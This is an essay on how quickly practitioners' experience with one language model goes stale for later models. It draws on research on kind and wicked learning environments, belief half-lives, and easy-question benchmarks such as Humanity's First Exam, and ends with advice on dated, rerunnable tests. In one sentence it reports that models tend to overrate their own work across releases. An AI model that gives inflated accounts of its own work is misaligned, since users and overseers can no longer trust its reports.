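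Some nurses in intensive care could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, because the early signs exist and the nurses had seen many sick babies. But no amount of practice teaches a trader to predict a single stock, because the price already reflects any reliable public sign. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under certain conditions.

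Feeling certain is a poor guide to whether someone has met the conditions for reliable intuition. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could predict which candidates would make good officers. He still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that the predictions were almost worthless.

Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if feedback is plentiful and accurate, and wicked if it is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) refined this by separating the setting where people learn something from the setting where they apply it. An environment is kind when the two match. Users of language models usually learn on an older model and apply what they learned to a newer one.

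### An argument against relying on experience

These ideas suggest an argument about practitioner intuitions:

1. An intuition is trustworthy only if the person learnt it from clear feedback and the regularities behind it still hold.
2. Each model generation changes some of those regularities.
3. Without testing, practitioners can't tell which ones have changed.

Therefore, experience with one generation is weak evidence about the next.

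The conclusion depends on the point about testing, which people often leave out. Someone who could tell which regularities had changed would drop the beliefs based on them and keep the rest.

### Fast feedback that can mislead

Within one generation, a model looks like a kind environment. Replies arrive in seconds, and a user can try dozens of prompts in an afternoon. A fixed version also stays the same until its developer replaces it. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions by James Shanteau, which found that experts do better when the thing they judge does not change.

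But a quick reply can be unclear feedback, because it shows only what one prompt produced once, not what another prompt would have produced. Users may also get no feedback at all. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid anything that went badly the first time and so never collect the evidence that would correct them. Someone who stopped asking GPT-4 to multiply long numbers would not have noticed when o1 could do it.

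Practitioners can produce the evidence for their own beliefs. Hogarth's classic example is a New York physician in the early 20th century who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the physician's unwashed hands spread the disease. A developer who believes that a model loses track of what it is doing on long jobs may split every job into short pieces. When the model completes the pieces, the developer concludes that splitting was necessary, despite never having seen the model attempt a whole job.

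People may also be getting less practice prompting models directly. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that in most of its sessions "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting". Someone who sees only the finished work learns less about how the model responds to a particular instruction.

### How much a new model changes

Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has learnt how well a test predicts job performance. The local university then lowers its admission standards, so the best candidates disappear from the applicant pool, but the manager doesn't know this and keeps predicting as before. People who use a product whose vendor has switched models without telling them are in the same position. Most practitioners know when they have moved to a new model, but they don't know how it differs from the old one.

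Cherny makes the best-informed case that experience goes stale. In a March 2026 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, Cherny described struggling with the fact that ideas that worked with an old model might not work with a new one. *All insights*, by ayushjj, quotes Cherny as saying that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier. That turnover probably overstates how much knowledge expired, since a team that constantly rewrites its code also replaces parts that still worked. On the podcast episode *Yejin Choi on AI and Common Sense*, the physicist Sean Carroll argued more broadly that people's intuitions are not very good in the middle of a phase transition.

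Some intuitions concern how training produces abilities in general, so a new release does not automatically make them out of date. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 work on chain-of-thought prompting, offered six basic intuitions of this kind in a 2024 talk at The AI Conference, about why language models work and how they will continue to improve with scale.

Hogarth and colleagues point out that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. Cherny has learnt such a pattern. According to ayushjj, Cherny sees a constant choice between doing engineering work that extends a model's ability by perhaps 10–20% and waiting for the next model. Cherny therefore distrusts particular tricks but relies on experience of how models improve.

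The previous section gave rough half-lives of 7 and 27 months. If a new model comes out every three months, these imply that between 74% and 93% of beliefs still hold after one release, and between 9% and 54% after eight releases, or two years. Experience is therefore fairly good evidence about the next ordinary release and much weaker evidence about a model several releases later. A release that introduces a new kind of training, as o1 did, can make many beliefs outdated at once.

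### Whether skill at probing carries over

Practitioners may keep a useful skill even when their beliefs expire. For Kahneman and Klein, one sign of real expertise is noticing when a case fits no familiar pattern. Someone who has tested many models may spot odd behaviour sooner and know what to vary next. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* uses a theory of adaptive expertise to argue that a similar skill is possible in business, where no two cases are quite alike.

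However, Kahneman and Klein also found that people are often skilled at one part of their job and not at another, without knowing where their skill ends. For example, auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Likewise, someone who is good at diagnosing a model's faults may be bad at predicting what the next model will do.

Armin Ronacher's trouble with the Pi editing tool illustrates both points. After using Opus 4.5, he wrongly predicted that future models would handle any well-described tool, but he later worked out when Opus 4.8 made its errors. This is only one case, and a proper test would give veterans and beginners the same unfamiliar model and compare how many attempts each group needs to find the model's limits.

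Experienced users can't rely on what they remember about older models, but if their skill at probing carries over, they can more quickly find out what a new one does.

### Three ways that beliefs expire

First, developers train against known failures. When a mistake spreads on social media, a developer can collect similar questions and reward the model for answering them correctly. The next release may then get them right, but this is weak evidence of improvement on related tasks that nobody complained about, especially if the original failure was widely known.

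Developers also build useful prompt techniques into training. The clearest case is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning steps. Models answered correctly more often when they wrote out steps, so training that rewarded correct answers also taught them to do this unasked, and the instruction became unnecessary.

The same can happen to software built around a model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built an app called MenuGen that read a photo of a menu, generated a picture of each dish and laid out a new menu. Dubach writes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy later saw Gemini do the whole job from the photo and one instruction, and that Karpathy concluded the app "shouldn't exist".

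Finally, general ability can rise past a threshold. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and never repairs a mistake finishes only 12% of 20-step jobs. At 98% per step it finishes 67%, and at 99.5% it finishes 90%. Users who see only finished jobs may think the model has suddenly gained a new ability, though each step has improved only modestly. Crossing a threshold can also make a helpful rule harmful, as happened with Claude Code's old rule about comments.

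Outsiders often can't tell whether a model has improved generally or been trained for a particular kind of test. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, consists of questions that leading models had failed, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Gemini 3 scored 48.4% on the test. Such a large gain on PhD-level questions probably reflects more than fixes for individual failures, but the score alone cannot rule out training aimed at that kind of exam.

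### Sorting beliefs by what they depend on

If these are the main causes, a belief should last about as long as whatever makes it true. Quirks of one model's training should disappear soonest, because the next round of training can remove them. Gaps in ability should last until models improve enough, and design constraints until developers change the design. Needs that come from the task should last longest, because they don't depend on the model. The table gives an example of each.

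| What the belief depends on | Example | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| A quirk of training | Sonnet 4.5 needs context resets on long jobs | 2 months |
| A gap in ability | Models can't reliably solve small Blocksworld problems | About 2 years |
| A design constraint | Written steps help with multi-step problems | Since 2022, and still does |
| A need of the task | A request must state any special condition | Since at least 2022, and still does |

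These examples fit the expected order, but other cases don't. The bias towards the last example in a prompt, which looked like a quirk of GPT-3 in 2021, appeared again in 2025 in models that read medical images. It has outlasted most of the gaps in ability described so far. The tendency of models to overrate their own work has also persisted through several releases. Both problems occur in more than one model, so they may come from something that many developers' training has in common.

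Practitioners can also easily make the order look right by deciding that a belief was about a quirk only after it disappears. In September 2025, an engineer could reasonably have blamed Sonnet 4.5's rushing on its limited context window, which is a design constraint. But Opus 4.5 also had a limited window and didn't rush. Practitioners can classify a failure more fairly at the time by trying the same task on models from several developers. A failure in only one model is probably a quirk, while a failure in all of them is more likely to come from a gap in ability or a design constraint.

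A design constraint can outlast the beliefs that people base on it. Many models still receive long numbers as groups of digits, but GPT-5.5 almost always multiplies four-digit numbers correctly, even without written reasoning. The belief that models cannot multiply is therefore out of date, although the difficulty that digit grouping adds to long sums is still a good explanation of many errors. Developers can also change the design, as Google appears to have done by giving each digit its own token in the Gemini models.

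Beliefs about what a task needs can also be too broad. Prompts for GPT-5.5, for instance, no longer need to include the date. People will still need to supply information that the model can't get any other way, such as a company's wish to see every complaint mentioned in a summary. Dubach writes that nothing fundamental stops developers from training models to have good taste in code. If so, people have to supply that taste because of a gap in the models' ability, and they may not always have to.

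### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The mistakes models still make on simple tasks provide another test of the sorting. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

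The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on each of four tries, or 16 correct answers in all. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed an average of only 86% of families. They could solve every family if one success in four tries was enough, so they failed families because they were inconsistent.

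The errors cluster on certain questions. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The leading models averaged 86%. A user who tries each kind of question several times can therefore learn which kinds the model tends to get wrong.

People make mistakes on these questions too. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, below the leading models' scores. The raters did not have to meet the 16-answer standard, so the comparison does not show whether people are more consistent.

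*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, probably in part because a model that has misread an image often reasons from the wrong details.

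Kelly and colleagues accepted an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Their results therefore show which kinds of easy question models still get wrong, but not how often models fail on easy questions in general.

Visual errors do not fit neatly into one category. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 518 image questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly. All eleven strong models solved 261 of them, and only two questions were missed by nine or more models. If one shared constraint caused most of the errors, the models would tend to miss the same questions, so many of these failures look more like quirks.

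But *GestaltBench* (2026) found that all the models it tested were weak at combining local details into a whole. People averaged 66% on a sample of its tasks. No model's median score across the 12 types of task was higher than about 8%, though the best model beat people on one type. Prompts that directed the models' attention helped them detect the hidden patterns, but the models still struggled to recognise the hardest ones.

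A harness can reduce some visual errors. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), running models as agents cut errors about size, distance and fit from 137 to 105. Cases where models mistook an overlap in a flat picture for objects lining up in depth barely changed, falling from 102 to 101.

The belief that models cannot see what people see has therefore become too broad. In July 2025, *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* reported that leading models could not read certain images that people recognise immediately, such as text hidden in scenery, and that more attempts did not help. The best models of late 2026 could solve every family in Humanity's First Exam within four tries. That exam used different images, so it did not retest the 2025 finding, and the low scores in *GestaltBench* suggest that hidden patterns are still hard for models.

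### Dating beliefs and keeping the failing tests

Practitioners can make their beliefs much easier to check by writing them down with the date, the exact model and its settings, the prompt, the number of attempts and how they judged the answers. For example, "On 3 December, this model at high effort put the kitchen on the wrong side of the hall in 6 of 20 attempts" is easier to test again than "AI can't read floor plans."

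Practitioners can then keep the failing example and rerun it on each new release. This counters the hot stove effect, because they try the task again even if they expect the model to fail. One success is not enough to show that the model is reliable. Even after 30 successes in a row, a model might fail about one time in ten, since a model with that failure rate would have a 4% chance of passing all 30.

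It helps to keep some tests private and include close variants. If a failing question has spread online, a newer model may pass only because its developer trained it on that question. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for a similar reason. Teams should also rerun tests their current model passes, since a new model can do worse, as Opus 4.8 did with Pi's editing tool.

Each workaround in a prompt or harness should have a test. Kahneman and Klein warn that a fixed procedure should replace human judgement only if changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete, and rules written for one model rarely meet that standard. When a new model arrives, the team can run the test with and without the workaround, removing one part at a time. If time is short, it makes sense to start with workarounds for the model's quirks and gaps in ability. Requirements that come from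 the task mostly need checking when the task changes.
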